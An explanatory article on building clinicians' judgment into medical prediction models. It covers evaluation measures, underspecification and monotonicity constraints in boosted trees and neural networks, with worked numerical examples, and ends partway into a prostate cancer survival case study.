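# Encoding Clinicians' Tacit Judgment in Medical Prediction Models

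## What clinicians know that a prediction model can miss

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's recorded features, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the probability of an outcome. The outcome may be a disease the patient already has or a future event, such as death within ten years. PREDICT, for instance, estimates the chance that a woman with early breast cancer will be alive in five years. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the prognosis of covid-19, and add that very few are in routine use.

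Much of that neglect comes from small samples, incomplete reporting and models with no clear link to any clinical decision. But a model can pass its statistical tests and make predictions that experienced clinicians reject, such as better survival at a later stage of cancer. For decades researchers have tried to prevent this by putting clinicians' judgment into the model as a rule its predictions must satisfy, a starting estimate, a filter on what it has learned or one more input. Whether that is wise depends on how good the judgment is and why the model went wrong.

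### How developers train and test a model

Developers start with the records of past patients with known outcomes. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predicted probabilities are as close as possible, on average, to what happened. Checking the model against those same patients makes it look more accurate than it is, so developers need to test it on patients outside the training data.

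Suppose a hospital tests a model on 100 surgical patients, 20 of whom die within a year. The model estimated a 10% risk of death for 60 of the patients, and 6 of them died. It estimated a 35% risk for the other 40, and 14 of them died.

The usual first measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. In 14 × 54 = 756 of these pairs, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. In another 688 the two risks were equal, and each of those pairs counts as half:

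$$\text{AUC} = \frac{756 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 688}{1600} \approx 0.69$$

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It is perfect here, since 6 deaths in 60 is 10% and 14 in 40 is 35%. But a model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every probability by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. For these 100 patients, the predictions would then add up to 0.2 deaths, when 20 occurred.

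Suppose the original model is tested at a second hospital. The patients there are an external test set, meaning patients from another hospital or period who are used to check whether a model still works. The model again gives 60 patients a 10% risk of death and 40 a 35% risk, but this hospital treats sicker people, and 12 of the first group and 28 of the second die. The AUC rises to 0.75, but the predictions add up to only 20 deaths, half the actual 40. The cause is a distribution shift, which is a change in patients, care or record-keeping between the training data and the place of use.

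Shifts can hurt the ranking too. Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three outside studies, with a combined cohort of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65, an average of results that differed widely between hospitals. The second version of the model does better, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Its performance still varied considerably between institutions, and staff faced many false alarms. Collins and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove a model "always valid", and that calling one "validated" is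 close to misleading.

None of these measures depends directly on whether a model's predicted risk changes with each feature in a medically sensible way. A clinician looking at the model's behavior may notice at once when the risk does not, but may struggle to explain how they know.

### Tacit judgment, and when it deserves confidence

Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", an idea better known in the wording of *The Tacit Dimension*, "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole, and cannot list them. Polanyi saw the same structure in medical diagnosis. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless until a student has learned to apply it at the bedside under a teacher, and the skill keeps growing with practice. Tacit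 judgment, in this sense, is what a clinician has learned from experience and uses in decisions but cannot fully put into words.

Polanyi noted that tacit knowledge can be partly made explicit. Motion studies, for example, can identify some of the acts that make up a physical skill, but never all. He also pointed out that a person can ride a bicycle perfectly well while holding an entirely wrong theory of how they do it. So questioning an expert should recover part of what the expert knows, but the reasons the expert gives may be mistaken even when the judgment is good.

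*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes research on neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses could not explain how they did it. Detailed interviews about particular incidents recovered part of this knowledge. The interviewers identified a range of cues, including some that were absent from the nursing and medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the cues, and the researchers turned them into a training program.

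Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of expert intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had studied its failures, and they expected to disagree. They ended up agreeing on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues to what is going on, even if the expert cannot name them. The expert must also have had a real chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. An expert's confidence is not one of the conditions, because people feel sure of bad intuitions too. As a cautionary example, they describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them and made his hunches come true.

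Kahneman and Klein rate medicine as an environment of "fairly high validity" overall, but they also cite a review that lists physicians and nurses both among the groups with genuine expertise and among those without. They do not go through medicine task by task, though their conditions for expertise allow a rough sorting. Spotting an infection in a newborn does well on both conditions, since early signs exist and a blood test soon settles the matter. Much bedside work in intensive care or anesthesia looks similar, because a wrong guess about a patient's blood pressure shows within minutes. Predicting ten-year survival after cancer treatment does badly on feedback, because the answer arrives a decade later, one patient at a time, often when the patient is under another doctor. An oncologist's conviction that advanced cancer kills sooner can still be well founded, but it rests more on trials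 and registries than on the results of that doctor's own predictions. Treatment makes even quick feedback harder to interpret. If a doctor expects a patient to deteriorate and steps in, and the patient recovers, nobody learns whether the doctor was right.

Clinicians have a poor record against statistical formulas. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, in which the formula was more accurate in 63, neither side was clearly ahead in 65, and the clinicians were more accurate in 8. They argue that this reflects how noisy and hard to predict the tasks were, and does not show that clinicians overlook strong cues. A formula's great advantage in such tasks is that it always gives the same answer to the same case. In an older study they describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients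 were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a simple regression to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the regression was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. A formula can apparently keep much of what a clinician knows and drop the inconsistency, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to encode judgment.

Expert systems, the first attempts to put expert knowledge into computers, ran on if-then rules that specialists wrote by hand. They date from the 1960s and were popular in the 1980s. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) explains that they stalled because a useful system needed a very large number of rules and nobody had a procedure for generating them, so the rule sets stayed incomplete and performed poorly. Polanyi's argument suggests that asking specialists for more rules would not have been enough, because they could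 write down only what they could state. The neonatal nurses, for example, could not state their cues until someone walked them through real cases. Attention moved to algorithms that learn from records with little or no human help, which removed the need for handwritten rules but also left out the experts' knowledge.

### Why the test score leaves the choice open

Learning from records has a weakness of its own. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define it roughly as follows. Training searches a large class of possible models for a model $f$ with a low expected loss,

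$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big],$$

where $X$ is a patient's features, $Y$ the outcome, $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong prediction and $P$ the population that supplied the training data. Often there is no single best model but a whole set with almost the same loss. The procedure returns one member of the set, and which one may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting point of training. Underspecification is this condition, in which one training procedure can yield many models with equal test scores and different behavior.

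The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. In the standard model, people become infected at a transmission rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early data determine only that rate. A disease with $\beta = 1.2$ and $D = 1$ grows at 0.2 a day, as does one with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$. The two curves are indistinguishable at first, but if the epidemic runs its course, about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak of the first disease and about 30% at the peak of the second. More case counts from the first weeks would not help much. A doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious can tell the two apart, and D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists do use such outside knowledge.

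Something similar happens with hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues took an existing model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead and trained it 15 times on data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, varying only the random seed and the type of one network component. On the ordinary test set, the 15 versions performed almost equally well, scoring between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of how well they picked out the true cases. The researchers then shifted the time of day of every entry in the test records and removed blood tests that do not bear directly on the diagnosis. Both changes mostly concern hospital routine, such as when the ward round comes or which panel a worried doctor orders, so a model that had learned physiology should have kept its predictions roughly the same. Instead, performance fell by different amounts across the versions.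 Even two versions that differed only in their seed were affected to very different degrees, and most of the decisions that changed in one did not change in the other.

A medical image classifier's diagnosis of a patient can depend on the random weights it started training with. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 image classifiers in batches of 50, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer within each batch. In their main experiments, almost all the models in a batch were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. Even so, models in the same batch disagreed on 1.2% of the images in the best case, a set of blood cell pictures, and on 50% in the worst, a set of breast ultrasounds.

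A developer who has only the test score has no basis for choosing among such models, because they all score the same. A larger test set from the same hospital does not solve this. It measures average performance more precisely, but the models may differ mainly on kinds of patients, or changes in routine, that the hospital's records hardly contain. Lockfisch and colleagues propose keeping many models and sending a case to a human expert when the models disagree. This catches the arbitrary predictions but misses cases where all the models make the same mistake, and their results include some of those. D'Amour and colleagues are wary of averaging the models because some are known to behave badly in other settings. It may therefore be better to pick a good one, which requires a criterion from outside the data, and clinicians are an obvious source.

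Some bad behavior comes from misleading data rather than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did predict cancer in those images, so the best-scoring model had to use it. Likewise, a well-known model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them faster and more aggressively. Correcting such behavior should lower the model's score on a test set with the same flaw. Under pure underspecification, the correction should not lower the score, since a better-behaved model with an equal score is already available. D'Amour and colleagues expect this, and in a preliminary result that supports it, a kidney model trained without the time stamps scored just as well as the original. So if forcing a model to agree with clinicians noticeably lowers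 its score, either the data are misleading or the clinicians are wrong.

### What "alignment" means here

A prediction model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as the people responsible for its use intend, beyond its test score. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in this sense. A hospital wants risk estimates that follow the course of disease and remain reliable when the laboratory changes its hours. As a stand-in for that goal, the training algorithm minimizes the average loss on old records. The loss doesn't show where the two differ, so somebody has to ask the people who would notice, and then change the model.

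"Alignment" is a newer term for what researchers have long called adding domain knowledge to machine learning. Vallon and colleagues trace the medical branch of this work back to at least the early 2000s. *Medical-informed machine learning* (Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna, 2024) reviews dozens of examples without using the newer term, and sorts them by the stage at which the knowledge enters: cleaning the data, constructing features, training the model, or correcting its output. Most of that knowledge was already written down in guidelines, disease classifications and formulas. The alignment framing adds a focus on knowledge that nobody has written down, and on finding where a finished model departs from it.

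The framing comes from language models. Their developers also train on a stand-in, the prediction of text. They then have people rank the model's answers, train a second model to predict the rankings, and adjust the first model so that the second scores its answers highly. Vallon and colleagues sketch a clinical equivalent, in which a clinician ranks several outputs for the same patient. An important similarity is that people can often recognize good behavior that they could not have specified in advance. The parallel is weaker at the ranking step. Most readers can say which of two paragraphs is better, but few doctors could say whether 18% or 24% is the better risk estimate for a patient without also seeing how each model reached its number.

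Unlike a preference for polite answers over rude ones, a clinician's belief that risk rises with age, or that a low heart rate is a bad sign in a certain group, is a claim about facts. Data from enough patients with known outcomes can refute it. Even the demand that a kidney model ignore the hour of a blood test is partly a forecast that hospital routines will differ or change. Vallon and colleagues start from the position that agreement with clinicians' accumulated experience is "crucial to building trustworthy models", but for beliefs about facts, that holds only as far as the beliefs are true.

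Some of what clinicians contribute is preference. Van Calster and colleagues discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons need a risk threshold above which to perform the more extensive operation. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed. Clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5%, which allows up to nineteen, to 40%, which allows up to one and a half. Follow-up data can show how many tumors are malignant at each level of predicted risk, but not how many unnecessary operations are worth performing to avoid missing one cancer.

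## Monotonicity constraints: fixing the direction of an effect

The direction of an effect is often the easiest thing for a clinician to state, for example that the risk of death rises with age or that survival falls with cancer stage. A developer can turn such a statement into a monotonicity constraint, a rule that a prediction may only rise, or only fall, as one feature increases and all others stay fixed. The clinician doesn't have to specify the effect's size or shape.

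XGBoost is a widely used program for training prediction models. Its documentation, in XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, defines an increasing constraint on a feature $x$ as

$$f(x_1,\dots,x,\dots,x_n) \le f(x_1,\dots,x',\dots,x_n) \quad\text{whenever } x \le x'$$

A decreasing constraint reverses the first inequality sign. Everything except $x$ is the same on both sides, so the rule compares a patient with a hypothetical copy who differs in one recorded feature, not with another real patient. A 50-year-old with stage 3 cancer may therefore have better predicted survival than an 80-year-old with stage 1 without violating the constraint. The rule must hold for every combination of the other features, with no exceptions for particular kinds of patient. It also allows the prediction to stay the same as $x$ changes.

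### Pooling groups that are out of order

When there is only one feature, a method called isotonic regression finds the estimates that obey the constraint and stay closest to the data. Suppose a hospital has 200 cancer patients and expects survival to fall with stage:

| Stage | Patients | Observed survival | Constrained estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.732 |
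| 3 | 80 | 0.74 | 0.732 |

Stages 2 and 3 are in the wrong order. The standard algorithm, "pool adjacent violators", merges them and gives both their weighted average:

$$\frac{20\times 0.70 + 80\times 0.74}{100} = 0.732$$

The estimate for stage 2 moves four times as far as the estimate for stage 3 because stage 2 has a quarter as many patients. The algorithm then compares the merged group with its neighbor, stage 1, and stops because 0.732 is below 0.80. If survival at stage 1 had been 0.72, the algorithm would have merged all three stages at 0.726.

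Pooling is sensible here because the reversal could easily be due to chance. With only 20 patients at stage 2, the difference of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.11. *A Machine-Learned Comorbidity Index* (2026) describes similar reversals in hospital data. Observed risk generally rose with the index's severity score but dipped in places when the researchers sorted patients into narrow bins. They attributed the dips to small samples and sparse outcome data, and isotonic regression smoothed them out.

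But the algorithm does not account for how strong the evidence is. With 2,000 patients at stage 2 and 8,000 at stage 3, the same difference would be about 3.5 standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as chance, yet the pooled estimate would still be 0.732.

### How boosted trees obey a constraint

Most clinical models use many features at once, and many of them are gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stage is above 1, and gives the same number to everyone in the same group, or leaf. A boosted model adds up the numbers from many small trees, trained one at a time so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. When the outcome is death or survival, a fixed formula turns the total into a probability of death, and a higher total means a higher risk.

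XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* derives the best value for a leaf:

$$w^* = -\frac{G}{H+\lambda}$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, $G$ is the sum of (predicted risk − actual outcome) over the patients in the leaf, counting a death as 1 and survival as 0. $H$ is the sum of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is each patient's predicted risk. $\lambda$ is a setting that shrinks the values toward zero.

The same 200 patients include 20 deaths at stage 1, 6 at stage 2 and 21 at stage 3. Suppose the model starts by giving everyone a 50% risk and, for simplicity, $\lambda$ is 0. If the first question separates stage 1 from the rest, the stage 1 leaf has $G = 50 - 20 = 30$ and $H = 25$, so its value is −1.2. The other leaf has $G = 50 - 27 = 23$ and $H = 25$, so its value is −0.92, and the later stages have the higher score, as they should.

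The program then tests a split between stage 2 and stage 3, which would give them values of −0.8 and −0.95. This split fits the data slightly better, so an unconstrained tree could include it, and stage 3 would then have a lower predicted risk than stage 2.

The documentation shows how to switch a constraint on but not how XGBoost enforces it for a single outcome. The source code in Debian's copy of *split_evaluator.h* (version 3.0.4) shows that XGBoost calculates the values on both sides of a proposed split. If they are in the wrong order, it sets the benefit of the split to minus infinity, so it never chooses that split. Stages 2 and 3 therefore stay together at −0.92, much as they did under pooling.

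Rejecting bad splits on stage is not enough, because a later split on another feature could undo the order. Suppose the next split on the later-stage side is on age, and the youngest patients there would get −1.3, which is below the −1.2 of stage 1 patients of the same age. To prevent this, the program takes the midpoint of the stage split's two values, −1.06, and makes it the minimum for every leaf on the later-stage side and the maximum for every leaf on the stage 1 side. The youngest later-stage patients then get −1.06. Because each tree obeys the constraint, their sum does too.

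The midpoint is stricter than necessary. Within this tree, it forces a young patient with stage 3 cancer to score at least as high as a very old patient with stage 1, although no clinician asked for this. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, give an example in which the two sides of a split have values of 0.3 and 0.6. The midpoint limits everything on the lower side to 0.45. One subgroup on that side has a true value of 0.7, which satisfies the constraint because its counterpart on the higher side is at 0.8. Their more careful method compares only corresponding groups and recovers the 0.7.

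In practice the difference may be small. On census data, their best method reduced the loss of LightGBM, a rival program that used the midpoint rule, by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at the best point. XGBoost's documentation warns that constraints can leave trees unnecessarily shallow because they may rule out every available split. Since version 3.4.0, when the values for an outcome are out of order, XGBoost's models with several outcomes instead give both sides of the split the same value.

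Hard constraints are also easy to build into the point scores that clinicians add up at the bedside. *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* re-estimates the points in an organ failure score. Each range of a measurement gets a whole number of points, and the points can never fall as creatinine rises, for example.

*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) reports the effect of hard constraints on an XGBoost model that predicts whether bladder cancer will come back. One test patient had a tumor of the lowest stage but the highest grade, meaning that its cells looked very abnormal. Grade should have raised this patient's predicted risk and stage should have lowered it, but in the unconstrained model, grade lowered it by 0.6 percentage points and stage raised it by 0.5. With seven constraints, grade raised it by 0.2 and stage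 lowered it by 0.3, and the predicted risk rose from 27.0% to 28.7%.

The constraints removed every violation the researchers had detected without reducing the model's ability to rank patients, as one would expect under underspecification. However, three features ended up with no effect instead of the expected one. A constraint only rules out the wrong direction, so if the data trend that way throughout, the closest permitted fit is flat. Clinicians may then find that a tumor characteristic they consider important makes no difference to the prediction, which could affect their willingness to use the model.

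### Penalties for violations

A hard constraint leaves no room for the expert to be wrong. The alternative is a soft constraint, which adds a penalty for violations to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{error on the data} + \lambda \times \text{size of the violations}$$

(This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in the leaf formula.) At $\lambda = 0$ the expert's advice has no influence, and as $\lambda$ grows the result approaches a hard constraint.

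An early version is in Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2005), *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*. They worked with Bayesian networks, which represent the relations between features as a diagram with a table of probabilities for each feature, and penalized a violation of size $\delta$ by $\delta^2$. To make the constraints hard, they raised the penalty's weight and trained again whenever the result still broke one. They thought the "proper solution" would be a prior belief in monotonicity that the data could revise, but it was too demanding to compute. To address the problem of flat effects, they required a minimum gap between neighboring levels, though models with such a gap improved more slowly as the data grew.

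Altendorf and colleagues chose the directions for five data sets from common knowledge and earlier publications, without looking at the data, and trained on between 1 and 50 examples. The constraints helped most when examples were very scarce. They failed on one of the two cancer data sets, which covers 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer. The researchers had assumed that survival would fall with age and with the number of cancerous lymph nodes, and rise with the year of the operation. When they checked afterwards, with each feature split into two levels, none of the three was related to survival on its own. A rule that always predicted the most common outcome did better than their model at every training size up to 50 examples.

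They concluded that their assumptions "were clearly incorrect". This may be too harsh, at least for the lymph nodes. Breast cancer staging routinely includes cancerous nodes because they predict worse survival, so reducing the node data to two levels may have hidden the effect. Either way, the advice did not help on these data.

Kokel, Odom and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Knowledge Intensive Gradient Boosting*, bring soft constraints to boosted trees. Wherever a tree splits on a feature that should raise the prediction, their method measures the violation as

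$$\zeta = \text{average on the left} - \text{average on the right} - \varepsilon$$

where the left side holds the lower values of the feature and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. If $\zeta$ is positive, the method lowers every leaf on the left by $\lambda\zeta/2$ divided by the number of patients on the left. It raises the leaves on the right in the same way.

Suppose 30% of 20 patients die on the left and 26% of 80 die on the right. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the violation is 0.04. Even at $\lambda = 5$, the top of the range in which Kokel and colleagues found consistent performance, the left value moves only from 0.30 to 0.295 and the right from 0.26 to 0.261. Later trees can move the values further, but the correction shrinks as the number of patients grows. With large samples, the estimates therefore stay close to the observed rates, whereas under pooling the constraint overrides those rates.

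Two of their 15 standard data sets are medical, and the results look good:

| Data set | Ordinary boosting | With soft constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland (heart disease) | 67.7% correct | 73.7% correct |
| Ljubljana (breast cancer recurrence) | 62.1% correct | 69.6% correct |

But each of these data sets has only about 300 patients, and Kokel and colleagues tested on a fifth of them, so each gain amounts to about four more patients predicted correctly. In the Ljubljana data, roughly 70% of patients had no recurrence, so predicting "no recurrence" for everyone would have done about as well as the constrained model. In a separate comparison, the soft constraints also did better than LightGBM's hard constraints, by 75.7% to 73.0% on Cleveland and 72.1% to 71.8% on Ljubljana. These results make it plausible that advice helps when data are scarce and noisy, but they are weak evidence about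 any particular clinical model.

Neural networks can use either kind of constraint. A network repeatedly multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a function that normally never decreases. If all the weights are positive, the output can only rise with the inputs. Developers make the weights positive by squaring them, as in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), or by taking exponentials, as Nguyen, Moreno and colleagues (2023) do in *MonoNet*. Such networks can approximate any monotone function.

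It matters where the developer puts the constraint. The 2025 survival model applies it to time, which is safe because the probability that an event has happened by a given day cannot fall as the days pass. MonoNet applies it only between an inner layer and the output, so the output may still rise and fall with a raw measurement such as blood pressure.

The penalty approach leaves the network's structure alone, and *DIM* (2025), a general method of this kind, did best with penalties of moderate weight. A clinical example is the glucose model for type 1 diabetes in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*. Its developers want to try out insulin doses and meals on a simulated patient, so the model has to respond to both in the right direction. Ordinary records can mislead it, since people take insulin when their glucose is high or about to rise. During training, the developers run each example three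 times: as recorded, with the insulin still active in the body multiplied by 1.5, and with the carbohydrates still being absorbed multiplied by 1.5. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{MSE}} + 0.10\,(L_{\text{ins}} + L_{\text{carbs}})$$

where $L_{\text{MSE}}$ is the ordinary squared error. $L_{\text{ins}}$ is the average amount by which extra insulin raises predicted glucose, counting only the cases where it does. $L_{\text{carbs}}$ is the average amount by which extra carbohydrate lowers it. The developers found that the correct directions carried over only partially when the model predicted several steps ahead. The formula has another gap, because 1.5 times zero is zero. When no insulin is active in the body, the penalty has no influence on how the model responds to a first dose.

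Some penalties that developers describe as monotone don't fit the definition. Shahid, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *A Genomics-Guided Multimodal Contrastive Learning Framework for Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer*, penalize their model when it predicts lower aggressiveness for a patient with a higher Gleason grade (a measure of how abnormal prostate cancer looks under the microscope) than for a patient with a lower grade. This compares two real patients who may differ in every other way. The grade is also a prediction target, not an input, so the penalty mostly repeats information already in the training labels.

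### Adjusting a model after training

A hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot retrain it. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) presents a method that needs only the model's predictions. The paper's motivating example is that survival should fall as cancer stage rises, a relationship also examined in the prostate cancer study by Vallon and colleagues. The method replaces each prediction $f(X)$ with an interval from $f(X)-\lambda^-$ to $f(X)+\lambda^+$, and makes the intervals just wide enough for a monotone model to fit inside them almost everywhere.

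To test a given width, the computer takes a patient, swaps in another patient's stage, and compares the intervals around the two predictions. The test fails if the interval for the later stage lies entirely above the one for the earlier stage. For example, predictions of 0.70 at stage 2 and 0.74 at stage 3 fail without widening. Widened by 0.02 in each direction, they become 0.68 to 0.72 and 0.72 to 0.76. A model that predicts 0.72 at both stages would fit both intervals.

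The hospital sets a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$ and runs the test on $n$ patients whom the developers did not use for training. The method then looks for the smallest widths that satisfy

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat R$ is the share of tests that fail. With 99 patients and $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 4 tests may fail. The chance of failure for a new patient is then at most 5% on average, provided the new patient comes from the same population.

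The main experiment used records from a power plant, where engineers know that output should fall as one measurement rises. The original model failed 75% of the tests. Overman and colleagues turned their intervals back into single predictions and compared the squared errors:

| Model | Tests failed | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 10.19 |
| Adjusted, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 10% | 10.47 |
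| Adjusted, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 1% | 14.46 |
| Retrained with a hard constraint | 0% | 16.21 |

Removing most of the violations raised the error only slightly, but removing all of them raised it by more than half. It is unclear whether clinical data behave the same way. A doctor might also find an interval harder to use than a single number, and the guarantee holds only on average, so some patients' predictions may still violate the constraint.

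Overman and colleagues also prove, in a simplified mathematical setting, that larger models and more data do not remove the need for such corrections if the recorded outcomes are biased. A large enough model learns the bias too, and more records with the same bias don't help.

### When one direction is wrong

All of these methods assume that the effect has a single direction, but many clinical effects do not. Altendorf and colleagues introduce monotonicity with the example of diabetes, whose risk rises with body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters. The risk of death, however, is lowest at a BMI somewhere around the low to mid twenties and higher on both sides, partly because serious illness makes people lose weight. A prediction model needs both sides of this curve, because very thin patients are in more danger whatever the cause.

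Suppose a developer nevertheless requires the risk of death to rise with BMI, in these invented data:

| BMI | Patients | Deaths | Observed risk | Constrained risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18.5 | 50 | 6 | 12% | 6.7% |
| 18.5 to 25 | 400 | 24 | 6% | 6.7% |
| 25 to 30 | 300 | 21 | 7% | 7% |
| Over 30 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 10% |

The constraint nearly halves the predicted risk of the patients in the greatest danger. The usual measures barely reflect this. The total number of predicted deaths is still exactly right, and the AUC falls only from 0.57 to 0.54. The fall would probably be even smaller in a model with a dozen other features.

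A single monotonicity constraint does not suit blood pressure, body temperature or blood potassium in acute care, because very low and very high values are both dangerous. One solution is to replace each feature with two others, the distance below the healthy range and the distance above it, and to require predicted risk to rise with each. Someone must then decide where the healthy range begins and ends.

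An effect can also change direction from one kind of patient to another. Intravenous fluid helps a dehydrated patient and can harm one with heart failure. Suppose a model predicts that a second liter would lower the risk of death by 5 percentage points in 90 dehydrated patients and raise it by 20 points in 10 patients with heart failure. The average change is

$$\frac{90\times(-5) + 10\times 20}{100} = -2.5$$

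so a plot of the average prediction against fluid volume slopes steadily down, while the predictions for one patient in ten go up. Developers often check a model with exactly this kind of plot. The plots in XGBoost's documentation set every other feature to its average value, so they describe a single imaginary patient. The penalty of Kokel and colleagues also works on averages, those of the two sides of a split. A developer who wants to find reversals has to draw a separate curve for each patient.

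A hard monotonicity constraint applies to every patient's curve, which is dangerous when the effect really does reverse in some patients. Requiring predicted risk to fall as fluid volume rises would force the model to treat an extra liter of fluid as harmless in a patient with heart failure.

Correlated features cause a subtler problem, because "all others fixed" may describe a patient who cannot exist. If a model contains height, weight and BMI, the BMI cannot change while the other two stay the same. Similarly, doctors determine cancer stage partly from tumor size and spread to lymph nodes, which the model may also include. Even when the patient is possible, a constraint may not produce the behavior clinicians expected. Suppose each stage adds 5 points to the predicted risk and chemotherapy subtracts 10, and that most stage 3 patients receive chemotherapy but few stage 2 patients do. The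 model satisfies the constraint on stage, but most stage 3 patients still get lower predictions than most stage 2 patients.

The mismatch arises because clinicians usually learn directions from whole patients. When they say that later stage means worse survival, they are describing what happens to people with advanced cancer, including the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. The constraint applies only to the effect of stage after the model has accounted for its other features, such as treatment and tumor size. The clinicians' statement can therefore be true even when the constraint is wrong, and adding a feature to the model changes what the constraint means. A developer who asks an expert for a direction should also show the expert the other features.

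Categories need an order before a constraint can apply to them. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a study of models that predict loan defaults, applies constraints only to numeric features because categories lack a natural order. A developer who wants to constrain cancer stage therefore has to code it as numbers, and the obvious coding can be wrong. Early bladder tumors may be Ta, T1 or Tis. Tis is confined to the bladder lining, like Ta, but is much more likely to progress, so an order based on depth alone would put it too low. Some databases also use 9 for "unknown", which a constrained model would treat as the most advanced stage.

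A missing value has no place in the order either. At each split, XGBoost sends patients with no recorded value to whichever side fits the training data better, so a missing result may count as high in one tree and low in another. Because doctors order many tests only when they are worried, a missing result can be a good sign. It can also be a very bad sign, as when a patient is too ill to attempt an exercise test. If the developer fills in the average result, even a model that correctly links better fitness to lower risk will predict this patient's risk as if their fitness were average.

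## Prostate cancer survival: constraints from a survey and choices between two models

The example of predicted survival rising at a later cancer stage comes from Vallon and colleagues, who trained a neural network and boosted trees to predict whether a man would be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. Predicted survival rose at some of the later stages in both models, but the two curves looked very different even though the models were trained on the same data.

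The researchers tried two ways of using clinicians' judgment. First they asked clinicians for general rules and built these into the trees as monotonicity constraints. Then they showed clinicians individual predictions from a constrained and an unconstrained model and asked which was better, much as language model developers collect feedback on answers. The constraints had roughly the effect expected under underspecification. The evidence from the choices is much weaker than the researchers suggest in their summary.

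### Nine rules from five clinicians

The records came from the National Cancer Database, which now covers about 72% of new cancer cases in the United States. Vallon and colleagues used 85,432 men diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 whose first treatment was radiation or removal of the prostate. Ten years later, 74.9% were alive. The models used 23 features, including age, other illnesses, type of treatment, insurance and the average income where the man lived.

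Several features describe the cancer. The T stage covers the original tumor, and the N and M stages record whether it has spread to lymph nodes and to distant organs. The stage group summarizes all three. PSA, or prostate-specific antigen, is a protein that prostate cells release into the blood. The Gleason patterns grade the two most common arrangements of cancer cells under the microscope, and doctors add the two grades to get the Gleason score. A score of 8 to 10 means high-grade disease.

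The researchers asked five clinicians in a survey what an increase in each feature would do to a patient's chance of survival if the other features stayed the same. They kept the features for which a majority saw a consistent direction, and reviewed them with their main clinical collaborator. Nine remained, all of which should lower survival as they rise: age, the comorbidity score (a count of other illnesses), the three stages, the stage group, PSA and both Gleason patterns. The team had considered taking the directions from published research instead, but expected this to be slow and doubted that anyone had written all of them down.

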